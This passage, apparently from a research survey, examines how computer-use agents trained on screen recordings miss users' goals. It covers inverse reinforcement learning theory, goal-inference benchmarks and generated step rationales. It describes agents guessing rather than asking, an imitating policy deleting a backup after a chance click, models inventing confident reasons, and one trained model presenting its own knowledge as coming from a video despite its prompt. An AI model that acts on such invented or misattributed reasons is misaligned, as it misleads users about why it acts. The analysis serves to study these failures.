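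In another of their examples, an expert faces four doors. The first always gives 1 point, but opening it requires a code. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each. The expert knows which door gives 2 points and opens it at once. The imitator learns to open one of those three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It never learns to enter the code because the expert has no reason to enter it.

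Asking the user is the desktop counterpart of the first door. People seldom have to ask what they themselves want, so recordings of their work contain few examples of asking, which is an agent's safest option. The clerk might ask the manager about open orders, but possibly by phone, which a screen recording would miss. This shortage of examples may be part of why agents in *OSWorld 2.0* tend to guess when they should ask, though those agents also had other kinds of training.

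If a policy receives its own past actions as input, one chance action can also lead it to keep imitating people who had a different goal. In the recordings, people who clicked "Don't Save" wanted to discard their changes. Once the agent has clicked it by chance, its history looks like theirs, and the most likely next actions are the ones they would take. It may go on to delete the backup copy too.

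None of this does any harm at steps where every goal leads to the same action. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a sufficient condition for a student policy to be able to match its teacher exactly:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

A student can match a teacher only if, given what the student observes ($o^S$), anything more that the teacher observes ($o^T$) makes no difference to the teacher's action ($a^T$). Someone who has decided to rename a file and selected it will press F2 whatever the reason for the new name, so the student can learn that step without the reason. But it can't learn what name to type without the reason. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, no amount of training will let the student match the teacher in both. Mammadov and colleagues avoid this problem by training the teacher to act only on information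 that the student will also have. That is possible with a simulated teacher but not with people whose work has already been recorded.

### What the theorems prove

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal from their behavior. It represents the goal as a reward function, which scores each situation or action by how desirable it is. Two results about this problem are relevant to the intent gap, and they depend on different assumptions.

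Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person always acts optimally, and describe every reward function that fits such behavior. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, let $a_1$ be the action that the person takes in each situation. These actions are optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

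$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards of all situations, $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another by taking action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the total reward a person can expect from each situation onward if they continue in the same way. The condition means that switching to another action would never lead, on average, to a better future.

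A reward of zero everywhere always makes the observed behavior optimal, because then no action is better than any other. Doubling every reward in a solution gives another solution. So even a complete record of optimal behavior leaves many possible rewards, though it excludes some. For example, if a person could discard their changes but always saves them, a reward only for losing changes doesn't fit. To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell suggest picking one that makes the observed behavior look as much better than the alternatives as possible. That is a sensible convention, but the recording gives no evidence that it picks the right reward.

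Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people act optimally. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the behavior $\pi$ must find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward, since one can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more footage could not narrow down the reward.

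Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. By this measure, three absurd explanations of why a person clicks "Save" are about as simple as any that fit. The person might want nothing and click by reflex, value clicking "Save" for its own sake, or hate clicking "Save" and always choose what they hate most. Reversing both the reward and the planner also yields an explanation of similar length. For example, a person who wants to keep their work and is fairly good at keeping it behaves exactly like one who wants to lose it and is equally bad at losing it.

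These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation happens to be the shortest. The paper also conjectures that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, and supports this with informal arguments. The theorems prove that inferring goals requires assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that behavior alone can't supply these assumptions. They don't prove that the task is hopeless. A vision-language model has probably learned many of these assumptions from text in which people explain themselves and one another, so it is better able to infer goals than the observer in the theorem.

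*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can recover a person's reward up to a constant by watching them pursue it in sufficiently different environments. The result assumes that the person usually picks better actions, but with some randomness of a known form. For the person planning a move, a useful change might be a jump in rents. Someone who mainly wants good schools may look at smaller apartments in the same district, while someone who mainly wants to leave may try another city. But web video rarely shows the same person pursuing the same goal in different circumstances.

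The assumed form of randomness also has to be roughly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model before an observer relying on that model draws wrong conclusions about the reward. The observer who became 89% confident from neutral searches made this general kind of mistake.

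### Objections

Long recordings often contain statements of the goal. Someone planning a move may write to their partner that they need a second bedroom before the baby arrives, which explains the move better than any number of apartment searches. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) formalizes this point. If the history available to the learner contains all the hidden information the expert acted on, the gap between learner and expert is at most of order $T^2\epsilon$, the usual bound for behavior cloning. Errors can still compound, but uncertainty about the goal no longer adds to them.

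The word "all" makes this condition hard to meet. The history must include the manager's phone call, and the policy must still have the relevant message in its input when it acts. Much of the available footage is tutorials a few minutes long, while the message may be a week old. The message also has to concern the right task. The office workers González and Mark observed divided their day among about ten areas of work and spent around 12 minutes on one before switching, so the last email on the screen often concerned something else. People also adapt the reasons they give to the reader. A tenant who writes to a landlord that they are "moving for work" may have left out the more important reason. The objection is convincing for continuous recordings over weeks, where many goals will eventually appear in writing, but it is weak for the short clips that make up most training data.

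Most everyday tasks have an obvious purpose. A person who opens an attached invoice wants to read it, and an agent seldom needs more information than that. If 98% of people at some screen want the same thing, the averaged policy will be right 98% of the time, even if no recording explains why. This covers much of ordinary computer use, which is a good reason not to exaggerate the intent gap. Mistakes in the remaining 2% can still be serious. An unwanted save is usually easy to reverse, but an email sent to a whole mailing list instead of one person isn't. Also, it is mainly the task itself that is obvious, not the conditions for doing it. A viewer can easily tell that the clerk wanted to remove a supplier, but not that open orders would have ruled it out.

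People often work out one another's goals from behavior without much trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observation alone. These assumptions vary between cultures, and the paper cites a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. A colleague who sees the clerk delete the row may guess the reason at once, but probably because they know that the company is cutting costs, which the recording doesn't show. A model could have similar background knowledge, but experiments are needed to measure how often its guesses are right.

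A person can learn a skill without knowing the teacher's motive, and so can a machine. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) present an algorithm that infers a reward from an expert's behavior and trains a policy on it. The policy performs nearly as well as the expert when judged by the expert's real reward, even though the inferred reward may never match it. An agent learning to operate software therefore largely doesn't need to know why people do what they do. It can learn from them how to rename files, filter tables and export documents without finding out their reasons.

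But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the expert's goal, and the agent's user may have a different one. Even near-perfect imitation of people who save their changes doesn't help a user who wants to discard them. The user can resolve this with an instruction, but only if the agent has learned to connect instructions with actions, which it can't learn from recordings that state no goals. A short instruction will also leave things out. For example, "Remove the paper company from the supplier list" identifies the row to delete but doesn't include checking for open orders first.

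## How well people and models infer goals from screens

In most experiments on inferring goals, an observer studies a recording of someone who was given an instruction, and a judge compares the observer's answer with that instruction. People can restate the instruction in full about four times in five, while models from 2024 managed it about half the time. Models do much worse at noticing that a person is stuck, and few experiments test whether observers can infer the reasons behind a task.

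### Reconstructing the instruction

*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) uses two datasets that other groups had built for agents: Mind2Web, which covers websites, and Android in the Zoo, which covers phones. Both contain instructions given to people, along with the screens and actions recorded as they carried them out. In the paper's test, an observer sees only the screens and actions and has to write the instruction.

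The team judged whether two descriptions mean the same thing by checking whether one goal satisfies the other. Goal A satisfies goal B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. For example, buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies the goal of buying a ticket to Edinburgh, but the reverse doesn't hold. Two descriptions match fully if each satisfies the other, and partially if only one does.

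Two language-processing specialists who didn't know the datasets each described 50 web recordings and 50 phone recordings. An annotator then applied the rule to their descriptions and to about 100 descriptions per dataset from each of two models.

| Descriptions compared | Web, full match | Web, partial match | Phone, full match | Phone, partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's and the instruction | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
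| The two people's | 81% | 10% | 94% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's and the instruction | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4's and the instruction | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

People missed the instruction mostly because the recording didn't contain the deciding detail. In one web recording, the person booked the only truck with 12-inch wheels, which was also the cheapest on the list. The instruction asked for 12-inch wheels, but both observers wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck. In a phone task, the instruction was to turn WiFi on, but it was already on. The person only opened the settings page, so observers thought the goal was to view the settings.

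This is clearest in the phone results, where the two observers agreed with each other 94% of the time but with the instruction only 76% of the time. When their answers didn't match the instruction, they had usually drawn the same reasonable conclusion from incomplete evidence, and watching more carefully would seldom have helped.

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) treats 80% and 76% as a practical upper limit for this task. It describes these figures as the rates at which people's descriptions matched one another, but they are the rates at which people's descriptions matched the instruction. With only 50 recordings per dataset, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points. A model trained on either dataset could also exceed the limit by learning which details the instructions tend to mention, without getting better at inferring goals.

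People were at least partly right about the goal in 93% of web cases and 98% of phone cases. They rarely misunderstood the task, and most of their mistakes were leaving out a condition or substituting another. These mistakes can still matter to an agent that learns from their descriptions. For example, if someone booked a truck for its wheels and it happened to be the cheapest, an agent that learned to book the cheapest truck would choose the wrong one when the cheapest had different wheels.

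On the web recordings, GPT-4's descriptions of the goal were often too general, while Gemini usually identified the task correctly but got details such as dates and locations wrong. Both occasionally included information in the goal that the person was unlikely to have had in advance. For example, if someone looks for recent news about Apple stock and opens an article, a model that has the whole recording may infer that they set out to read that particular article.

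### Summarizing each step first

Cohen and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run on the user's device and infer goals there, so that screenshots wouldn't have to leave it. Small models struggled with a whole recording at once, so the team split the work into two stages. In the first, a model summarizes each action, using the steps just before and after it for context. Each summary lists the relevant details on the screen and what the person did. The model may also speculate about the person's intent, but only in a separate field, which the software deletes. In the second stage, a fine-tuned model combines the summaries into one statement of the goal.

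To score the result, Gemini 1.5 Pro broke the inferred goal and the original instruction into separate facts, such as booking a flight, flying to Los Angeles and leaving on Friday. The F1 score reflects how many facts the two share. On the web recordings, the two-stage method scored 0.752 with a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The same model scored 0.659 when it reasoned over the whole recording at once, and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730.

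On AndroidControl, a phone dataset, the two-stage method scored only 0.630, partly because the reference answers were the original instructions, which a recording doesn't always reveal. For example, a person might be told to delete all emails from a certain sender when there weren't any. Experts wrote new descriptions of 100 phone recordings, and on these the method's score rose from 0.596 to 0.701. But the new descriptions give what a careful viewer would conclude, so the higher score measures agreement with other observers and doesn't show that the model recovered more of the original instructions.

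The summaries sometimes omitted a detail that the instruction contained, such as a date, so a model trained to produce the full instruction from them learned to make up plausible details. Cohen and colleagues therefore removed every detail from the training answers that the summaries didn't support. The share of the model's stated facts that were correct rose from 0.756 to 0.814, while the share of true facts it found fell slightly, from 0.773 to 0.746.

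### Recognizing when someone is stuck

*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and less predictable work by recording 54 novices for a total of 67.5 hours as they used ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The tasks, such as designing a poster for a music festival or a logo for a bakery, had no fixed steps or result. Participants thought aloud as they worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted labels from their speech and the video, and people checked the labels. The models being tested received 32 frames from a short clip, without the sound.

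The first test was to recognize which of nine states the user was in: preparing, planning, exploring options, performing actions confidently, frustrated, debugging a problem, seeking outside help, waiting, or assessing the result. The best of eight models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, got 44.6% right, compared with 11% for random guessing. Giving it the user's previous state raised its accuracy to only 45.6%.

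Models recognized only 7% of frustration cases and 4% of debugging cases, and labeled about 70% of each as performing actions or exploring options. A user who is stuck often clicks around and undoes things, which the models misclassified as progress.

Some of the models' errors may come from the lack of audio. The definition of frustration includes sighing and complaining, which a silent clip doesn't convey. In one example, a user of the video editor CapCut pauses and says "That's very strange, honestly." Without the remark, the pause could equally mean the user is thinking. GUIDE doesn't report how well people do on the same silent clips, so it is unclear how much better a model could get.

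In the other tests, the models had to identify what the user was trying to do at that moment, whether the user needed help, and what kind. The table shows the best result from any of the eight models, first from the video alone and then with correct information about the user added to the prompt.

| Question | Simple guessing | Video alone | With the user's state | With the user's state and goal |
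|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the immediate goal? (four options) | 25% | 71.4% | 72.6% | not applicable |
| Does the user need help? | 66% | 69.8% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| What help do they need? (four options) | 25% | 55.0% | 62.2% | 82.8% |

Users needed help in 66% of the clips, so a program that always predicted they did would be right 66% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right only 39.5% of the time because it missed 91% of the clips in which users needed help. When it did detect a need, it was usually right, so it would seldom interrupt anyone unnecessarily.

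The improvement from adding the user's state is less impressive than it looks, because the state almost determines the answer. Of the 416 clips labeled as frustration, 415 were also labeled as needing help. An assistant working from silent video would have to recognize the frustration on its own, which the models could rarely do.

Models chose the right help much more often when they were given the state and goal. The weakest model, InternVideo2.5, rose from 23.7% to 73.9% with this information, well above the best model's 55.0% without it. Here too, the added information came largely from the users' speech. This is good evidence that an assistant benefits from being told the goal, but it doesn't show that a model can infer the goal from the screen.

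The models in this test are several generations old, and there don't seem to be published results for newer ones. Newer models would probably score higher, especially where the older ones overlooked visible evidence.

### Giving advice without being told the goal

An assistant can sometimes give good advice without knowing the person's wider purpose. In *The Invisible Mentor*, Yan, Head and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes one frame every five seconds from a recording of someone using Excel. GPT-4.1 then lists the person's actions, identifies inefficient stretches and suggests up to three improvements. When one person cleaned up a column with several rounds of Find and Replace, the system proposed a single formula instead, which is useful advice whatever the spreadsheet is for.

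The team tested the model's list of actions on 25 recordings of people doing short tasks, such as inserting a row or renaming a sheet. They noted which of 14 tasks each person had done, and a human rater compared the model's list with these notes. The F1 score was 90.5%. The model missed bold formatting in 58.3% of the sessions where someone used it and font color changes in 35.7%. This test covers only actions, so it doesn't measure how well the model inferred people's goals.

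In a second study, 20 people worked on a longer data problem and then rated suggestions from the system and from Microsoft's Excel Copilot. They found the system's suggestions more useful and more relevant to what they had just done. Yan and colleagues write that most participants described its suggestions as closely tied to their own actions, but the paper lists only nine of the 20. The system also had an advantage in the comparison because it had a recording of the whole session, while participants had to describe their work to Copilot in writing.

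*FC-MIR* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant for phones. The assistant selects the most informative frames from a recording, states what the person wanted and suggests what to do next. Four experts scored its output for 30 recordings, comparing it with a reference description of each task. The stated intents earned 90% of the available points for being reasonable, but the suggestions earned only 59% for usefulness. The experts disagreed about usefulness, with one giving the suggestions 80% of the points and another giving them 40%.

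FC-MIR counted 22 problems in the stated intents, 19 of which involved missing or vague information. For example, one person filtered a list of laptops to prices between 500 and 900, and the model reported only that they wanted information about laptops. This is a more basic failure than missing a condition that someone gave by phone, because the person had entered the price range on the screen.

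Models also mistook the gray placeholder text in search boxes for words the user had typed. An app may suggest a restaurant there, and a model can then conclude that the user was looking for it. An assistant that repeats this mistake would treat an advertiser's suggestion as the user's wish. The team's prompt warns about the mistake at length.

Earlier screens help models avoid some errors. On 20 recordings from people, a model's suggested operations earned 30 of 40 points for usefulness when it received frames from the whole recording, and 16 when it received only the last screen.

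### Who set the goals in these tests

Most people in the web and phone datasets weren't pursuing their own goals. Mind2Web's annotators proposed tasks for popular websites, guided by examples from a language model, and then performed them. The phone instructions came from crowd workers, researchers, language models and technical documentation. The tasks are short, averaging 7.3 steps in Mind2Web and 5.5 in AndroidControl.

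The person in these recordings who booked a truck with 12-inch wheels did it only because the instruction said to, which leaves no wider purpose for an observer to find. The same would be true if the clerk who deleted a supplier had been taking part in such a study. If the instruction were "Remove the paper company from the supplier list," an observer who wrote exactly that would get full marks without knowing about open orders.

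The selection of recordings also makes the test easier. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that the recorded person succeeded. They discarded 17% of the phone examples and about 5% of the web examples, including those in which the person hadn't completed the instruction. They also asked the two observers to write goals that didn't depend on memory or personal circumstances. These choices keep the scoring fair but remove much of what makes real recordings difficult. They acknowledge that people outside such studies switch between tasks, change their minds and make more mistakes.

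The tests with freer tasks have some of the same problems. GUIDE let novices choose their own design for a poster, but it assigned them the poster and named the task in the models' prompt. In FC-MIR, an agent following instructions produced 260 of the 310 recordings.

*Act2Intention* comes closer to ordinary behavior. It includes two months of phone use by 90 people, who wrote down their intentions when they switched between apps. Software scored how similar each inferred intention was in meaning to the written one, with 1 meaning the same. Commercial models from 2024 and earlier scored between 0.17 and 0.32, while smaller models trained on the dataset scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Some of that improvement came from learning the participants' phrasing, since a separate measure of word overlap rose from about 5 or less to 50 out of 100. The intentions are also brief and limited to one app,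 such as ordering a latte without ice, and don't include why the person wanted it or whom it was for.

A test of how well wider purposes can be inferred would need recordings of people doing their own work, followed by interviews about what they wanted and what limits they had to respect. Sapkota and colleagues ask users of their system to endorse, edit or reject the life goals it infers, so at least the person concerned judges the inferences. It would also help to have people watch the same silent recordings as the models, to measure how much the screen can reveal.

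Such a test should also give credit for recognizing uncertainty. For the truck booking, the best-supported answer was that the person might have wanted the lowest price or the 12-inch wheels. The matching rule would have scored that answer as only a partial match, but a lucky guess about the wheels as a full one.

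## Supplying the missing goals and reasons

Developers can attach a goal or a reason to a recording in four ways. They can use what the person said while working, have a language model write a reason for each step, have a model write an instruction that fits the whole recording, or ask the person. The table uses invented quotations to apply each method to the clerk who deletes a paper company from the supplier list.

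| Method | What it might produce | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | "Now I right-click the row and choose Delete, so it drops off the list." | The person, while acting |
| Generated rationale | "I no longer need this supplier, so I'm deleting its row to keep the list current." | A model that has the screens and the action |
| Instruction written backwards | "Remove the paper company from the supplier list." | A model that has the whole recording |
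| Asking | "My manager wants fewer suppliers, and I checked that this one has no open orders." | The person, in answer to a question |

Only the last answer mentions open orders. The generated rationale sounds like an explanation too, but the model made up the part about no longer needing the supplier.

### What narrators explain

Tutorial makers usually talk while they work, and the transcript is easy to obtain. Lu and colleagues use the speech from one minute before each action to one minute after it. If the videos they labeled make up all 7,377 hours of their filtered footage, there is a labeled action about every 17 seconds, so the two minutes cover about seven actions. A model must then match the sentences to the actions. Xie and colleagues point out that speech and screen activity often don't line up in time. A presenter may announce three steps and then perform them, or click first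 and explain afterwards. A wide window captures the relevant speech in both cases but also includes remarks about neighboring steps.

Narration is good evidence for the purpose of a step. In the GUIDE recordings, Yang and colleagues found remarks that state the immediate goal, such as "I'm going to align these objects" and "I'll try another color". Xiong and colleagues select for such explanations by giving a video their top score for clarity only if the presenter explains the reason for the operations or what they should achieve.

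These explanations are mostly about the software itself. A presenter might say that freezing the top row keeps the headers visible, but seldom says why the table was made or who will read it. In a tutorial, the presenter often made the table to teach viewers. The supplier list is invented, so there is no manager and there are no open orders. Someone narrating their real work could mention both, but people rarely say aloud what they already know.

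### Reasons written by a model

Lu and colleagues have GPT-5 write a reason for every step. The model receives the type of action, its details (such as the typed text or click position), screenshots from before and after, and the transcript. It returns a short description of the action and a "thought" of four to eight sentences, written in the first person as if by the presenter. The paper gives two condensed examples: "type query into the search box to reveal results" and "scroll to bring the 'Settings' button into view". Both explain the step by its effect on the screen but don't explain why anyone wanted the results or the settings.

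GPT-5's instructions make it likely to invent some reasons. They describe speech as a weak hint about the reason for an action and give priority to the screenshots if the two conflict. That is sensible for establishing what happened, but speech often provides more evidence of why. The instructions also tell GPT-5 to avoid hedging, so it has to write several confident sentences even when neither the screenshots nor the speech show why the presenter clicked.

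GPT-5 also has to explain actions that the presenter never took. If the 65.8% accuracy from the hand check holds for all 1.52 million steps, about 520,000 have a reason for the wrong action. GPT-5 may detect some of these errors from the screenshots, but the required output has no field for reporting them. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes similar mismatches in existing datasets, where the generated reasoning sometimes supports a different action than the recorded one, and adds a filter to remove them. It also reports substantial differences between the reasoning that GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 generate. Some of these differences are probably in style and thoroughness, but a rationale still depends on the model that wrote it as well as on the recording.

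Reconstructing the thinking behind recorded actions is easier when the task is known. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do this from the screenshot, the earlier steps and a description of the task. The model had to infer only the person's approach. Web video seldom comes with a task description, so a model has to infer the task as well.

### Instructions written backwards

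When Gemini 3 Pro labels a video for Xiong and colleagues, it also writes the instruction the person might have been following, as a one-sentence summary of the "core intent". It gives a first-person reason for each action. According to the prompt, "To open the file" is too thin a reason, and the reason should connect the previous step with what is now on the screen.

An instruction written backward from a recording can be useful even if the person had something else in mind. If the clerk was really merging two supplier lists, the recording still correctly demonstrates "Remove the paper company from the supplier list", which anyone can check against the screen. The instruction also gives the policy a goal to condition on. If recordings of people who clicked "Don't Save" are labeled with the instruction to discard the edits, the policy can learn when to click it instead of averaging over what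 everyone did at that dialog box.

The model can still base the instruction on the wrong detail, as the observers of the truck booking did. It can also leave out a failure. In Gemini's output format, a completed task ends with a "finish" action whose only listed status is "success". If a presenter tries to merge two cells, gives up and types the heading into one cell, the model may describe the task as typing a heading.

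Splitting a video into tasks can also hide how one task depends on another. Xie and colleagues have GPT-5.5 group the actions into sub-tasks, each with its own instruction and plan, so that a video with several unrelated workflows becomes several trajectories. But if the clerk looks through the open orders before deleting the row, and these steps are split into "View the open orders" and "Remove the paper company", the agent can no longer learn that the first was a condition for the second.

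Ordinary quality checks don't detect such losses. Five raters gave the trajectories from Xiong and colleagues an average of 4.62 out of 5 for accuracy, diversity and relevance. None of these criteria covers whether the stated intent was the person's own, which the raters had no way of knowing.

### Asking the person

The person being recorded can explain their goals and reasons while working or afterwards. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a study where people play three games without knowing the goal and think aloud throughout. The researchers tell them that a detailed explanation matters more than finishing quickly. This should produce a good record of how people form a goal, but it probably also changes how they play. An accountant who followed the same instruction would work more slowly and perhaps more carefully than usual.

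People also fall silent when they concentrate. In *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design* (2025), a study of moderation tools on Facebook and X with screen reader users, the interviewers broke long silences with questions such as "What are you trying to do on this screen?" They asked more questions after each task. *PointAloud* (2026) tries to automate this encouragement to talk by placing prompts and feedback near the mouse pointer. It notes that users of earlier systems often didn't know what the system was capturing, and that feedback could interrupt them. Its study had 12 participants.

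For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked people about their own shopping, an advantage over asking about assigned tasks. Participants used Amazon as usual for four weeks with a browser extension that logged their actions. After certain kinds of action, a pop-up had an 8% chance of appearing and asking them to explain what they had just done. The 51 people who contributed sessions gave 604 reasons across 28,904 actions, about one for every 48.

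The team then tested whether the reasons helped four models predict a shopper's next action. When the models weren't given the shopper's profile, also removing the earlier reasons lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 22.1% to 21.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 10.8% to 10.1%. It slightly raised the other two models' accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasons are valuable, but this is weak evidence either way. The test sessions came from a filtered dataset with 207 reasons for 527 sessions, so at least 60% of the sessions in that dataset contain none.

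For office work, asking one question per task would probably be more informative than asking many about clicks. The question could cover what the work is for, who will use it and what must not go wrong. If someone switches between areas of work about every 12 minutes, as in González and Mark's study, a 30-second answer each time would take up about 4% of the working day. People can also give tidy or incomplete reasons, especially if they expect their employer to read them, but the clerk would at least have a chance to mention the open orders.

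### When a reason fits but isn't the person's

An agent trained on generated rationales learns to write one before it acts. Let $h_k$ be the screens, rationales and actions so far, $r_k$ the next rationale and $a_k$ the next action. Training then reduces

$$-\sum_k \left[\log \pi(r_k \mid h_k) + \log \pi(a_k \mid h_k, r_k)\right]$$

The first term is small when the policy writes what GPT-5 wrote, and the second is small when the policy then takes the labeled action. Neither term includes the person's real reason, so the policy learns to give the kind of plausible reasons GPT-5 writes.

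This doesn't remove the uncertainty about the goal. At the "Save changes?" box, the chance of each action is now

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h, r)$$

If 70% of the rationales say that the person wants to keep the changes, the agent will write this about 70% of the time and then click "Save". It is still guessing what its user wants, but it now states the guess confidently in the first person. One benefit is that a user who reads the statement before the click can correct it.

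The goals and reasons an agent writes down influence what it does next. *ReflAct* (2025) compares a small Llama model with and without a written thought before each action, on 134 simulated household tasks. The thoughts lowered the average entropy of the model's choice of action from 1.23 to 0.30. If entropy is measured in nats, that is equivalent to going from 3.4 equally likely actions to 1.3. Inserting a wrong thought made inappropriate actions more likely. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), an early attempt to train agents on thoughts as well as actions, an agent trained only on correct thoughts wrote a wrong one about picking up a blue box and kept acting on it until it ran out of steps.

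The clearest example of an invented reason comes from online shopping. *Shop-R1* (2025) prompts a model to "predict the user's rationale" for each action, but the prompt already states that people who leave the site found nothing they wanted. Some of them may have been comparing prices or waiting for payday. This matters because leaving is common. In the dataset behind *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), 86% of 31,865 sessions ended without a purchase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reasons in that dataset. *Customer-R1* (2025) uses the same model to fill the gaps in the OPeRA data, where only 207 of the 5,856 filtered actions have a reason from the shopper. It accurately describes the results as "plausible supervisory signals".

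*UI-TARS* (2025) recognizes part of the problem. A model that knows the action in advance may bend its reasoning to fit. The remedy is to have a model generate thoughts and actions without access to the recorded action, and to keep a thought only if it led to that action. This filters out reasons that don't lead anywhere, but it can't choose between two reasons that lead to the same place. If $q$ is the generating model, the ratio of two reasons among the thoughts it keeps is

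$$\frac{q(r_1 \mid h)}{q(r_2 \mid h)} \times \frac{q(a \mid h, r_1)}{q(a \mid h, r_2)}$$

Suppose $r_1$ is that the paper company went bankrupt and $r_2$ is that it delivered late. Both lead to deleting the row, so the second factor is about 1. If the model assigns bankruptcy four times the prior probability of late delivery, it will output bankruptcy as the reason four times as often, regardless of what happened at this company.

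Rewarding agreement between thought and action has the same limit. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) scores this agreement from −1 to 1 and converts the score $s$ into a reward of $(s+1)/2$. An agent that writes "type" and then clicks loses reward, which helps catch careless actions. But an agent that writes "I should click Delete because the firm went bankrupt" and then clicks Delete earns a high reward even if the firm is doing well.

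### Video-as-Experience

*Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai et al., 2026) keeps the soundtrack of tutorials and extracts written guidance from them instead of a list of actions. Its 9-billion-parameter agent first tries a task without help. It then watches a video of its attempt, in which a synthetic voice describes each action, and scores the attempt from 0 to 9. If the score is below 7, the agent starts again with guidance from a YouTube tutorial. It makes at most three attempts and, if none reaches 7, submits the one with the highest score.

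To train the part that writes the guidance, the team paired tutorials with logged human demonstrations of the same kind of task. For each pair, the model writes nine versions of the guidance. Version $g_i$ earns the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^* \mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<t}^*, g_i)$$

where $q$ is the task, $o_{\le t}$ the screens so far and $a_t^*$ the demonstrator's action at step $t$. If a version raises the probability of every correct action from 0.5 to 0.6, its reward rises from −0.69 to −0.51. The model learns to write more like the versions that score above the average of the others.

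The reward doesn't depend on whether the guidance is faithful to the video. In one example, the task is to create a second sheet and merge some cells under the heading "Investment Summary". Gemini 3.5 Flash describes how the tutorial merges cells, and how to unmerge them. The trained model gives steps for the whole task, including the exact heading to type, and presents them all as based on the video, although its prompt forbids using its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues describe Gemini's guidance as more faithful to the video and their model's as better adapted to the task. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the acting agent, slightly more tasks succeeded with the trained model's guidance (62.4%) than with Gemini's own (61.7%). Losing some faithfulness is acceptable when the aim is to get a task done. But if developers used the same kind of reward to produce people's reasons, it would favor useful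 reasons even if they were invented.

The table shows success rates for the 9-billion-parameter agent on OSWorld-Verified and on about 220 tasks from CUA-Gym, another collection of computer tasks.

| System | OSWorld-Verified | CUA-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the underlying language model | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations, one attempt | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| The same, up to three attempts with self-scoring | 45.7% | 20.3% |
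| Full system, guidance from silent video | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| Full system, guidance from video with sound | 50.0% | 26.3% |

The full gain on OSWorld-Verified is 8.8 points, but the gain over the agent that also had three attempts, which is the closest comparison, is 4.3 points. The video guidance and its training therefore account for at most 4.3 points, or about 16 of the 369 tasks. Most of that gain came from office software, where success rose from 37.1% to 47.9%.

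Removing the sound lowered scores by 3.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and 2.1 on CUA-Gym. The paper reports that audio adds 6 and 5 points, but those figures match a comparison with a different model, Qwen3.5, using silent video. Without sound, the tutorials barely helped on OSWorld-Verified but kept most of their benefit on CUA-Gym. The model had learned to write guidance from videos with sound, so one trained on silent video might show a smaller drop.

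A stronger agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less from the tutorials. It completed 67.7% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with repeated attempts and self-scoring alone, and 68.7% with the trained model's guidance added. These tests also state the goal in the instruction, so they can measure whether narration helps an agent carry out a task, such as by naming the right button, but not whether narration reveals why someone wanted the task done.

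### Checking the reasons

The most direct check is to compare generated reasons with the reasons people gave for their own actions. A developer could hide the 604 answers in OPeRA, have a model explain the same actions, and ask judges whether each pair means the same thing. With 604 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The result would apply to shopping, so a developer working with office recordings would also need to collect a few hundred answers from the people recorded, because other viewers' explanations are no substitute.

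As a second check, the developer can give the model the clerk's screens but tell it that the clerk deleted row 15 instead of row 14. If the model explains the false deletion as fluently as the real one, a fluent explanation isn't evidence that a label or a reason is right. The developer can similarly test whether the model uses the narration by substituting the transcript of another video. If the reason stays the same, it probably didn't come from what the presenter said.

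The model should also be allowed to leave the reason blank. Sun and colleagues allow this for their guidance, using the answer "No information available" when a video contains nothing useful. If a click is unexplained, a blank rationale is better than four confident sentences, and the policy can still learn from the action.

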